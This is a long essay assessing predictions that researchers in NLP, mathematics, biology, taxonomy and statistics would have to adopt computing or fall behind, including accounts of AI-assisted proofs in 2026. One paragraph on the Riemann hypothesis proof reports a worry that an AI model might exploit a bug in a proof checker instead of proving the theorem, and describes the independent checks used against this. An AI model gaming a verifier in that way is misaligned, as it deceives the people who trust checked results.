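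No single series covers the following years. Gururaja and colleagues counted citations across the ACL Anthology. *LLLMs* (2025) used a *large language model* to find papers about such models, which are networks trained to predict words in enormous amounts of text.

| Year | What the papers did | Share of papers | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cited GloVe, a set of word vectors | 21% | Gururaja and colleagues |
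| 2021 | Cited the paper that introduced the transformer | 27% | Gururaja and colleagues |
| 2021 | Cited BERT | 46.7% | Gururaja and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Concerned large language models (ACL papers) | Over 75% | *LLLMs* |
| Early 2025 | Concerned large language models (preprints on language) | About 80% | *LLLMs* |

The citation figures include papers that cited BERT without using it and miss papers that used other networks. Church and Liberman wrote in 2021 that nearly all papers at the top venues used machine learning, and that many favored systems that learn a task from start to finish.

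### What became of the older specialisms

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 active authors, about 5% of those eligible, conducted in May and June 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Half agreed that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically every important problem, although respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would say so. Thirty percent expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half within ten years.

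Doubts about neural networks had evidently not driven people out of the field by then. But the survey measured opinions, and many doubters were presumably using the networks anyway. It also could not reach anyone who had stopped publishing. One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described peers from linguistics departments who had left the field because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

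ChatGPT then eliminated "entire types of research", according to R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, who told Quanta Magazine that researchers are used to losing a single project to a competitor. Christopher Potts of Stanford had worked extensively on classifying sentences as positive or negative, a once-central problem that is now peripheral. Doctoral students formed support groups, and many who had begun their dissertations had to change direction. Liam Dugan, then a student at the University of Pennsylvania, remembered some "quiet quitting" but knew nobody who left.

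These 19 interviews can't show how many careers ended, and Quanta Magazine mostly spoke to people who had done well. Still, they suggest that specialisms became obsolete much faster than the people who worked in them. Someone who had spent years on sentiment classification knew how to program, design a test and read the literature, and could use those skills to study language models.

### The bitter lesson

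*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) generalizes from such cases to all of AI. Sutton, known for work on programs that learn by trial and error, argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off. A breakthrough then comes from search or learning, general methods that can use far more computation. He says these methods win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. Leo Breiman had urged statisticians in 2001 to take up algorithmic methods for partly similar reasons.

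One of Sutton's examples is a US government speech recognition program in the 1970s, in which statistical systems competed with systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Jelinek agrees that the best entry, Dragon, was statistical, though he was hardly neutral, and his employer, IBM, later hired Dragon's makers. Sutton's other examples include chess and Go, where programs that relied on massive search beat those that imitated human players.

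The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), stressing how much of a successful network people still design. Sutton partly concedes this in his essay, writing that modern vision networks use only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means looking for the same pattern everywhere in an image, and people built it in because they knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Church and Liberman object instead that at every stage of the field's history, some combination of approaches beat the best pure one. They cite colleagues who found that purely neural programs for reading text aloud gave impressive demonstrations but made embarrassing, hard-to-fix mistakes on arbitrary text.

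Since 2019, language research has mostly matched the claim in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that make use of more computation win in the long run. But the essay is about long periods, so it gives a researcher little help in choosing a method for the next three years. Neural networks were already a general learning method in 1990, and a student who chose them then would have waited about two decades for them to overtake other methods.

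### The short life of new skills

Early adopters of neural methods had to keep replacing their skills. Manning helped create GloVe in 2014, and its share of citations reached 21% in 2019. But BERT had appeared in October 2018, and its vectors, unlike GloVe's, changed with context. Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey, told Quanta Magazine that researchers dropped many projects when BERT came out. They then wrote so many papers about BERT that people called the work "BERTology". GPT-3 and ChatGPT later drew attention away from it.

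So most of the researchers who were shocked by ChatGPT in late 2022 had already adopted neural networks. At the EMNLP conference a week after ChatGPT's release, someone asked whether this would be the last NLP conference. Hugging Face, a company that had helped make transformers easy to use, let go some of its researchers. Nazneen Rajani, who worked there, recalls that a manager advised choosing between building large models and adapting them.

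Latecomers could catch up quickly. Researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that shared software had cut the time a new student needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. A student who ignored word vectors in 2015 and began with BERT in 2019 would have missed some publications but very little they still needed to know.

Some early adopters gained a lasting advantage. Rajani published one of the first open recipes for reproducing ChatGPT, which helped attract investors to a startup. Sam Bowman checked results for a benchmark's public ranking, noticed that scaled-up versions of old ideas kept winning, and later joined Anthropic. In both cases, being close to the work seems to have mattered more than mastering any one technique. Early skill couldn't make up for a lack of money. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI compared large models to the Large Hadron Collider, because progress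 now required machines that few institutions could afford to build.

### Half right, with the methods flattened

Lawrence gave no deadline, so a ten-year limit applies, which ended in 2025. The remark implied but didn't state that researchers had to adopt deep learning, and they did so well before 2025. Whether the penalty came true depends on what Lawrence expected to be flattened. The field itself was publishing about twice as many papers a year as before ChatGPT, so the claim was half right in 2025 and still is in December 2026.

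If Lawrence meant the field's methods, the claim was right, because neural networks had replaced hand-built features and most separate systems. It may also have been right about researchers who refused to use them. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said anyone trying to break with the dominant approach would get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". But critics of language models could have distinguished careers. Emily Bender, who considers the turn to chatbots a dead end, was president of the ACL in 2024.

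Michael made the claim more explicitly in 2025, saying that NLP would become irrelevant if it didn't adapt and that this had already happened to some extent. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen disagreed, saying that nobody had solved language. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) gives Michael's claim some support. Active NLP researchers published about 80% of their work at the field's own venues from 2015 to 2020 but 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% to 31%. If this shift continues, NLP could disappear as a separate field while most of its researchers keep their jobs.

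## Mathematicians and computer proof

Neural networks replaced most of the older methods in language research within about ten years. In 1993 mathematicians read that computers would similarly replace the traditional proof, and for most of the next three decades that prediction looked plainly wrong. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and some of the earlier judgments against the prediction no longer hold.

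A *proof* is a chain of logical steps from accepted starting points, called axioms, to a conclusion. A computer can help by working through a long list of cases, checking that each step of a finished proof follows from earlier ones, or finding the proof itself. Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others.

Mathematicians first used computers in proofs to check lists of cases. The four color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries have different colors. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it, by ordinary reasoning, to a statement about some 2,000 particular maps, and a computer confirmed that statement in about 1,000 hours. *The Death of Proof* (Horgan, 1993) quotes the mathematician Pierre Deligne, who did not accept such proofs. Deligne believed a proof only after understanding it, and he thought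 a computer's mistakes were much harder to find than a person's.

Appel and Haken's program checked every case, which is much stronger evidence than testing a large sample. By the early 1980s, computers had confirmed a conjecture by Franz Mertens for the first 10 billion whole numbers, but further computations in 1984 showed that it eventually fails, possibly only among numbers as large as 10^(10^70).

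### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks a proof line by line. The user has to write the proof in a formal language, which leaves no room for "clearly" or "it is easy to see". Suppose the user wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, and has defined an even number as twice some whole number. The proof goes as follows:

1. Call the two numbers m and n. By the definition, m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b.
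2. Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).
3. Since a + b is a whole number, m + n is twice a whole number, and so it is even.

The program accepts the second line because its library contains the rule for taking out a common factor, which somebody proved from the axioms. If the user writes 2(a + b + 1) by mistake, the program rejects the line.

However, the program cannot check whether the user has defined "even" sensibly. If the user defined it as four times a whole number, the same three steps would work with a 4 in place of each 2, and the program would accept a correct theorem about the wrong numbers. So people still have to read the definitions and the theorem statement, but they can skip the proof.

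The most widely discussed proof assistant today is Lean, which dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A small component called the kernel checks every Lean proof. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that users also export important proofs to other checkers, because separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. A formal proof is thus a *checkable output*, a result that anyone can test reliably and with little effort, whoever or whatever produced it.

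### Less proof or more

Horgan's article appeared in Scientific American in October 1993, four months after Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem, a problem more than 350 years old. Wiles had worked in near isolation for seven years and used no computer, not even to write the paper. He saw learning to do computer investigations as "a separate skill" that would take time from the real problem. Horgan nevertheless asked whether the proof was "the last gasp of a dying culture".

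Horgan had several reasons. Proofs had become so long that, by one observer's estimate, only 0.1% of mathematicians were qualified to judge Wiles's. Computer experiments were becoming respectable, and funding agencies wanted applications. Keith Devlin, who wrote a column on computers for mathematicians, expected proof to become less important over the next 50 years. Horgan comes closest to describing a penalty for mathematicians who didn't adapt when he remarks that jobs were scarce and young mathematicians could not safely ignore the calls to move toward computing and applied work.

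In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, Aaronson later objected that Horgan had lumped together several trends, including numerical simulation, machine-generated proofs and proofs by video. The objection is fair, and it is hard to judge whether Horgan's article was right because some of those trends went much further than others.

Zeilberger (1993), in *Theorems for a Price*, put the penalty far more bluntly. Mathematicians who went on insisting on rigorous proof might come to look like "a fringe sect of harmless eccentrics". Zeilberger worked on identities, statements that two expressions are always equal, and had developed with Herbert Wilf a method that turns a large class of them into routine calculation. Some of these calculations were too long to be worth paying for, but a much cheaper test could make the answer nearly certain. A simple case shows the difference:

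(a + b)³ = a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³

Multiplying out the left side of (a + b)³ = a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³ proves the formula for all numbers. Someone could instead test it with a = 2 and b = 5, which gives 343 on the left and 8 + 60 + 150 + 125 = 343 on the right. A false formula might pass one such test by luck, but it would be very unlikely to pass many with numbers chosen at random.

Zeilberger expected mathematicians to settle for near-certainty and to print the price of a full proof next to the result. If proving A would cost p and proving B would cost q, a theorem that relied on both would be priced at p + q. He imagined an abstract from about 2100 stating that the Goldbach conjecture, which concerns sums of primes, is true with a probability above 0.99999, and that settling it completely would cost $10 billion. He thought mathematicians would probably stop keeping track of the prices eventually.

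*Theorems for a price* (Zeilberger and Andrews, 1994) reprints Zeilberger's essay with a reply by George Andrews, who called the Wilf–Zeilberger method a "godsend" but found "not one scintilla of evidence" for the essay's forecast. Andrews asked for computer-discovered identities that mattered elsewhere in mathematics and were too complicated for Zeilberger's own algorithm to prove. Without such examples, nobody had shown that mathematicians would ever need to give up certainty. He also advised skepticism about grand predictions of life in 2193.

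*The QED Manifesto* (1994) predicted that computers would make mathematics more rigorous. Its anonymous writers wanted a single public system containing all important mathematics, with every proof checked by machine. They hoped people would one day consult the system to learn whether a theorem had been proved. Either a person or a program could write a proof, since a simple checker could test both kinds. They did not expect the system to help much with discovering new mathematics.

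The manifesto set no deadline and did not warn that anyone would become obsolete. It was far more concerned with why anyone would join. Mathematicians earn jobs and funding by publishing in major journals, so a young researcher could reasonably ask, "Why should I risk my future" on a small piece of someone else's computer system? The manifesto admitted that it had no clear answer.

### Wrong after ten years

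By 2003 mathematicians had not lowered their standards, as the history of the Kepler conjecture shows. Kepler proposed in 1611 that nobody can pack equal spheres more tightly than a grocer stacks oranges. Horgan's article mentions a disputed 100-page proof by Wu-Yi Hsiang. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced another proof, which relied on large computer calculations. A leading journal appointed twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it.

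Zeilberger forecast that mathematicians would become increasingly content with 99% certainty. Hales was not content with it, and in 2003 began a project to formalize the whole proof in proof assistants. Zeilberger later told the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli, who had defended rigorous proof, that De Toffoli was right about "tomorrow", but he maintained his forecast for the day after. In *Opinion 141*, he gave it a deadline of at most fifty years, which has not yet passed.

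The QED system had not been built either. Wiedijk (2007), in *The QED manifesto revisited*, wrote that mathematicians used nothing like it and that it was not much closer than in 1994. Across all proof systems, specialists had formalized 77 of a list of 100 well-known theorems, and Georges Gonthier had formalized the four color theorem. But Wiedijk thought that covering undergraduate mathematics alone would take more than a hundred person-years.

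Wiedijk gave two main reasons for the delay. Few people worked on formalization, partly because it had no "killer application". After months of work, the user had a file that confirmed what everybody already believed. Formal proofs also looked like computer code, which most mathematicians didn't want to read. According to Wiedijk, his colleague Henk Barendregt liked to ask people when the future the manifesto described would come, and noticed that those with more experience of formalization gave more pessimistic answers. Wiedijk still expected that future to come earlier than people thought.

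### The library grows

Hales's project finished in August 2014, eleven years after it began. Hales and more than twenty co-authors published the result in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). The formal proof removed the referees' remaining doubt, but it also showed that fully checking one difficult proof this way could occupy a team for a decade.

Lean's users then built up Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Wiedijk had found that no library had both many contributors and a coherent structure, a problem Mathlib largely solved. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's most prominent mathematicians, publicly asked for a formal check of a proof he did not fully trust. Johan Commelin, who took on the task, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he feared spending two years on the work only for other mathematicians to shrug. By July 2021 Lean had confirmed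 the crucial part of the argument.

Some of the library work seemed even less urgent. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the theory behind the Riemann hypothesis and a precise statement of the hypothesis, though there was no proof to check. Meanwhile, AI systems were learning to write Lean. According to a timeline by the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, in October 2025 a Lean proof written largely by AI settled a problem posed by Paul Erdős.

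### What AI proved in 2026

The results of 2026 differ in who could check them and how.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, from 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square have four such pairs, and the corners of a rhombus made from two unit equilateral triangles have five. Erdős had proposed a limit on how fast the number can grow as points are added, and the model showed that some arrangements exceed it. The Decoder (2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. They checked it in the traditional way, by reading it.

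By July, an AI model called Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. According to the conjecture, if a transformation's formulas are polynomials and a certain measure of its local stretching is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo it. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. A reader only has to calculate the stretching and confirm that two different points end up in the same place. Mathematicians did not need a long review or a proof assistant to accept the result.

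*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18 and had formalized the proof in Lean a day later. Hales's team took eleven years to formalize a proof of the Kepler conjecture. The proofs differ in length and a much bigger library was available for the later one, so comparing the times means little, but formalization was clearly no longer the slow part.

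On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. The nontrivial zeros are the inputs where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones. The hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

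Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people have ever written. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
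- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several checkers accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

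These precautions addressed a new worry that an AI model might exploit a bug in a proof checker rather than prove the theorem. Breitner writes that some people wondered about this as models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

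The result is certain, but so far nobody can explain it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In 1993 Ronald Graham told Horgan that it would be discouraging if a computer confirmed the Riemann hypothesis with a proof people couldn't understand. That is close to what happened, although mathematicians have had only two weeks to study the code. Very long proofs also existed before AI. The proof of one classification theorem about finite groups ran to nearly 15,000 pages in some 500 articles, and people said that Daniel Gorenstein was the only mathematician who had understood all of it.

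Hardly anyone foresaw when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. David Mumford, a judge for a $100,000 prize for the first profound theorem devised by a computer, told Horgan in 1993 that nobody would win it, "not 100 years from now". Zeilberger thought that the Riemann hypothesis would probably seem trivial in two hundred years. A month before the proof, Tao guessed about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters expected it in 2035 a week beforehand.

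### Are non-users becoming obsolete?

Young mathematicians are worried. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) collected anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. DeepTech reports that there were 268 answers and that nearly 70% of respondents had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. The questionnaire started in one department at MIT and spread from there, so it probably attracted people with strong feelings about AI. On the other hand, the answers came in before the Riemann proof.

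The survey measures expectations, and it doesn't show that avoiding AI is what puts mathematicians at risk. Many respondents already used it. According to DeepTech, more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so, and about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. DeepTech attributes this largely to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Users of the technology therefore still expect to suffer, as weather forecasters did in the 1950s. Adoption claims predict harm to those who don't adopt, but the harm expected here would fall on users as well.

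Access to the technology may matter more than willingness to adopt it. OpenAI used internal models for the unit distance result, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. Even the most enthusiastic university user might not have been able to compete with them. Alpöge's training also seems to have mattered. According to the account summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the process.

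Alessandro Masullo had worked on the hypothesis for nearly twelve years but lost the race to prove it. Masullo hurriedly released a 940-page manuscript when the news broke, but says it is far from ready. If it can be completed, it might be the first proof that people can read.

Institutions have started to respond, so far without requiring anyone to use AI. The clearest examples come from theoretical computer science, a neighboring field that also works by proof. For its 2027 edition, the conference STOC limits each author to five submissions, makes all submissions public under the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC 2027 program committee (2026) says it adopted the rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding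 them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as either of the two previous editions received.

In *How Will We Judge?*, Lance Fortnow (2026) describes a hiring proposal from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them. If one applicant had produced forty papers with AI since July and another had written three by hand, a committee that counts papers would choose the first. Under the proposal, it would read no more than three from each, and the second applicant might well explain their papers better.

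These measures reduce the advantage of producing papers quickly, the main advantage AI gives. They reward understanding, which a mathematician can have with or without AI. Students get similar advice. Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, says researchers can no longer ignore AI, but tells beginners to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with it. Not everyone will follow these rules, though. The STOC rules are experimental, the hiring proposal is not binding, and a department under pressure may keep counting papers.

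It is also too early to observe who gets hired. WashU's *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* says that tenure, cautious hiring and long training delay the effects of any disruption, and suggests that a fall in graduate enrollment could take another five to seven years. More than 20 mathematicians gave interviews in the summer of 2026 for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about their own work, and a fair number said that AI had helped them in limited ways. The interviews predate the autumn results, but the mathematicians who described such limited help could evidently still do their jobs without AI.

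### From wrong to half right

| Claim | After ten years | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horgan: computers will transform how mathematicians find and confirm proofs, and the old way is dying (penalty implied) | Wrong | Half right |
| Zeilberger: most mathematicians will give up certainty, and those who insist on it will become a fringe | Wrong | Wrong |
| *The QED Manifesto*: mathematicians will rely on machine-checked proofs (no penalty stated) | Adoption not true | Adoption narrowly true |

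The verdict on Horgan's claim changes because the best-known results of 2026 depended on computers. Mathematicians who work without them can still publish and get hired. The change is based on about six months of results, and a stricter judge might wait to see whether ordinary papers also come to depend on computers. Horgan's suggestion that mathematicians would have to accept provisional truths remains wrong.

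Zeilberger's essay predicted that mathematicians would give up certainty because it would cost too much, but certainty has become much cheaper. Nobody had to accept the Riemann hypothesis as 99.999% likely. Andrews's objection, that mathematicians would not abandon proof while they could still get one, has held up for more than thirty years. Zeilberger does deserve more credit than Andrews gave him for foreseeing machines that work alongside human mathematicians, and his prediction would be half right if it were read only as a claim that computers would take over much of the proving.

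The manifesto named no penalty for not adopting, so it shouldn't be counted as an adoption claim. Its writers expected people to do most of the formalizing and considered machine discovery a distraction, but its prediction came true because AI did the formalizing. AI also supplied the killer application that Wiedijk had found missing, since nobody would have trusted 17 million lines of machine-written argument without a checker.

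A verdict of "wrong" therefore means only that a claim has not come true yet. How likely that is to change depends on what has kept it from coming true. For formal proof, the main obstacle was the labor required, and AI removed it within about two years. But AI has instead weakened Le Roy Ladurie's claim that historians must become programmers. Better computers therefore can't be expected to make every failed prediction about them come true.

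Late reversals also distort any tally of old claims. A claim that is wrong today may later turn out to be half right or early, but a field seldom gives up a technology it has come to depend on, so scores tend to improve with age. The claims of the 1990s would have scored lower in 2007 than they would now.

The ten-year verdict was more useful to the people who had to decide at the time. A student who gave up traditional proof in 1993 because of Horgan's article would have waited 33 years, most of a career, for events to justify the choice. Wiles ignored the advice, and Horgan later recounted that when experts found an error in Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, he corrected it.

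## Six shorter cases, from taxonomy to radiology

Biologists, taxonomists, statisticians, geographers and sociologists have all read warnings like the one Horgan gave mathematicians in 1993. Radiologists have too, but radiology is a clinical profession, so its outcome doesn't count toward the record for research fields.

### Biologists and sequence databases

In *Towards a Paradigm Shift in Biology* (1991), Walter Gilbert wrote that "biologists not only must become computer-literate, but also change their approach". Gilbert, a molecular biologist at Harvard, had shared a Nobel Prize for work on reading the sequence of chemical letters in DNA. At the time, a biologist usually found a gene by experiment, copied it, read its sequence, and did more experiments to learn what it did. Gilbert expected that all genes would soon be in public databases. Biologists would then start with a conjecture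 and the data already available, and test the conjecture in the laboratory.

The basic step is to compare a new sequence with stored ones. If it closely resembles a gene that biologists already understand, it may do something similar. For example, ACGTTGCA and ACGTAGCA agree at seven of eight positions. That sounds impressive, but of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible eight-letter strings, 25 agree with the first one at seven or more positions. A database with 10 million random starting points would therefore contain about

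10,000,000 × 25 / 65,536 ≈ 3,800

equally good matches by pure chance. Only much longer matches mean anything. Gilbert warned that biologists had to understand enough of how such programs work to use them effectively.

Gilbert warned that the next tenfold increase in data would "divide the world into haves and have-nots" unless every biologist learned to search it. The databases were growing by 60% a year, fast enough to become ten times larger in about five years. He thought searching them was no harder than searching the scientific literature by computer.

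Gilbert also expected the prized skill of DNA sequencing to lose its value. In 1970 each of his graduate students had to make restriction enzymes, the proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. By 1976 laboratories bought all of these enzymes. He predicted that within five years laboratories would buy sequencing in the same way. He told worried colleagues that a doctorate proved they could solve new problems, whatever the technique.

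Gilbert's forecast that the whole human sequence would be available by the end of the decade was nearly right. *Human Genome Project* dates the announcement of a working draft to 2000 and a more complete version to 2003. The databases had been hard to use and full of unanalyzed data, but they became so valuable that papers describing them were among the most cited in science, as Wilson reported in *The Rise of Biological Databases*.

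Biologists' approach to research changed less. A National Academies report placed Gilbert's new paradigm in a data-intensive branch of molecular biology, alongside another branch that studied how proteins work in the cell. About two decades after Gilbert's article, biologists who worked only with existing data still saw themselves as a growing minority.

The deadline used here is the end of the decade, the latest date Gilbert gave. By then the claim was right for biologists who study genes, because someone who never compared a new sequence with known ones would have had little to publish. But Gilbert addressed biologists in general, and many ecologists and anatomists still publish without using sequence data. The claim was therefore half right in 2000 and still is in December 2026.

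### Taxonomists and DNA barcodes

Taxonomists describe, name and classify species, traditionally by anatomy. By the end of the twentieth century they were short of money and academic interest, according to Scientific American's *Bending to Bar Codes*. In *Biological identifications through DNA barcodes*, Hebert, Cywinska and colleagues (2003) wrote that taxonomic expertise was "collapsing" and that DNA barcodes were the "sole prospect for a sustainable identification capability". Paul Hebert estimated in *Barcoding Life* that identifying life by anatomy would require 15,000 taxonomists "in perpetuity".

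A *DNA barcode* is a short stretch of one gene, about 650 letters long in animals. Researchers read it from a specimen and look for the closest match in a library of barcodes from identified specimens. The gene comes from the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondrial DNA differs more between species than the DNA in the cell's nucleus does, and it is easier to recover from damaged samples. Two moths probably belong to different species if they differ at 20 of the 650 letters, or about 3%, and to the same species if they differ at only two.

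Hebert's team reported in Scientific American that barcodes alone distinguished about 98% of the species they tested. Most of the rest had separated recently or interbreed, and for those the barcode narrowed the choice to a few candidates. But taxonomists had already recognized the species tested, so the figure shows how well barcodes reproduce taxonomists' work, not that barcodes could have replaced it.

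Barcodes are harder to assess when they disagree with earlier taxonomy. Hebert and colleagues concluded that *Astraptes fulgerator*, a butterfly known for 250 years as one species, was ten species. Andrew Brower reanalyzed the data in 2006 and found support for between three and seven groups. Comparing barcodes shows how much two animals differ in one gene, but someone still has to decide how much difference makes them separate species.

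Will and Rubinoff argued in *Myth of the molecule* (2004) that DNA barcoding fell short of all its stated goals and gave up the benefits of studying anatomy. Unlike a barcode, which only labels an animal, anatomy can show what it eats or how it moves. In 2005 Kipling Will, Brent Mishler and Quentin Wheeler proposed what they called integrative taxonomy, in which DNA is one kind of evidence among several.

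Barcoding has since become a large enterprise. *20 Years of DNA Barcoding* (2023), from Hebert's University of Guelph, describes a collection there of more than eight million specimens. But taxonomists still describe many new species from anatomy alone. When Michael Sharkey and colleagues named about 400 Costa Rican wasp species in 2021, mostly by their barcodes, other taxonomists objected strongly.

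The claim is half right as of December 2026, because it concerned identification, and large surveys of insects or of DNA in river water now depend on sequences. It was probably half right in 2013 too, though with more doubt about adoption. It would be wrong if judged by how taxonomists describe new species. Neither reading supports the word "sole", because people still identify species by anatomy.

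### Statisticians and algorithms

Two prominent statisticians warned their own field that it was leaving data analysis to others. Friedman's *Data Mining and Statistics* (1997) examined commercial programs for data mining, the automatic search for patterns in large databases. Nearly all the programs offered methods developed mostly in other fields, such as decision trees and clustering, but almost none offered linear regression or hypothesis tests, the core of a statistics course.

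Jerome Friedman thought statisticians could concentrate on what they did best, using probability theory to draw conclusions from data, or define their field by its problems and treat computing as one of its basic tools. He called the first option "highly defensible", but said the field's role in the information revolution would then "steadily diminish over time". He did not recommend either option, but worried that the best students and some prominent statisticians were already moving to other fields.

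Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, was more insistent. Leo Breiman had spent thirteen years as a consultant before joining the statistics department at Berkeley. He divided users of statistics into two cultures and estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first. They begin by assuming a formula for how nature produced the data, such as

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + random noise

and use the data to estimate the b's, which show how strongly each factor affects the outcome. The conclusions are only as good as the formula, and Breiman complained that statisticians seldom checked it properly. The second culture makes no such assumption. It looks for any procedure that predicts well on data held back for testing.

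Breiman's preferred procedure was the *random forest*. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 50. A forest contains many trees, each grown with some randomness, and they vote on the answer. Voting helps if the trees make different mistakes. Three trees that are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, produce a correct majority with probability

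0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78%. Real trees learn from much the same data and share some of their mistakes, so the gain from each extra tree is smaller.

Breiman tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, lowered this to 17.4%, and the forest lowered it to 12.3%. The two methods also ranked different measurements as most important. Breiman concluded that a formula that predicts poorly is a poor guide to the causes of an outcome, even if it is easy to read.

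He saw statisticians turning toward real-world problems and wrote that this trend had to continue "if we are to survive as an energetic and creative field".

The journal printed replies with the article. In one, David Cox accepted that pure prediction works best for some tasks, such as short-term economic forecasts. But many questions concern conditions that the data don't cover, such as how many cancers Americans would avoid if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. A procedure that only extends existing patterns answers such questions poorly, and Cox thought they required some understanding of the underlying process.

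Bradley Efron doubted such comparisons. He wrote that new methods always look better than old ones because researchers can easily choose favorable examples and put less effort into tuning the old method. His objection applies to the hepatitis comparison, since Breiman had developed random forests himself. Bruce Hoadley, who worked for a credit-scoring company, agreed with much of the article but described a case where the older method did better. His ordinary logistic regression with 162 weights, more than textbooks advised, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000.

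Opinions of the article still differ. A 2021 commentary, also called *The Two Cultures*, called Breiman's observations important and timely but argued that he had mistaken one component of science for the whole. *Remembering Leo Breiman*, a tribute written after his death, described the article's attitude as unfortunate.

Statisticians were slow to act on such advice. In *50 Years of Data Science*, David Donoho traces the advice to John Tukey in 1962 and finds that it had little apparent effect before 2000. He knew of several departments that still put nearly all their effort into theory. Universities meanwhile set up programs in *data science*, which combines statistics with computing. When the University of Michigan launched a $100 million data science initiative in 2015, only one of the more than 20 speakers at its opening symposium came from the statistics department. Donoho adds, however,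 that statisticians were heavily involved behind the scenes.

Student numbers don't suggest that statistics is in decline. Pierson's *Undergraduate Statistics Degrees Up 474% Since 2010* counted 4,942 American bachelor's degrees in statistics and biostatistics in 2020, up from fewer than 900 a decade earlier. Data science then began to grow faster, and Pierson's *Data Analytics, Data Science Degrees See Large Increases in 2022* (2023) reported a 15% fall in master's degrees in statistics. In October 2026 Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, described statistics degrees as steady and growth in data science as "staggering". These figures measure what students want to study, and many may have chosen statistics for the computing that Friedman and Breiman wanted it to include.

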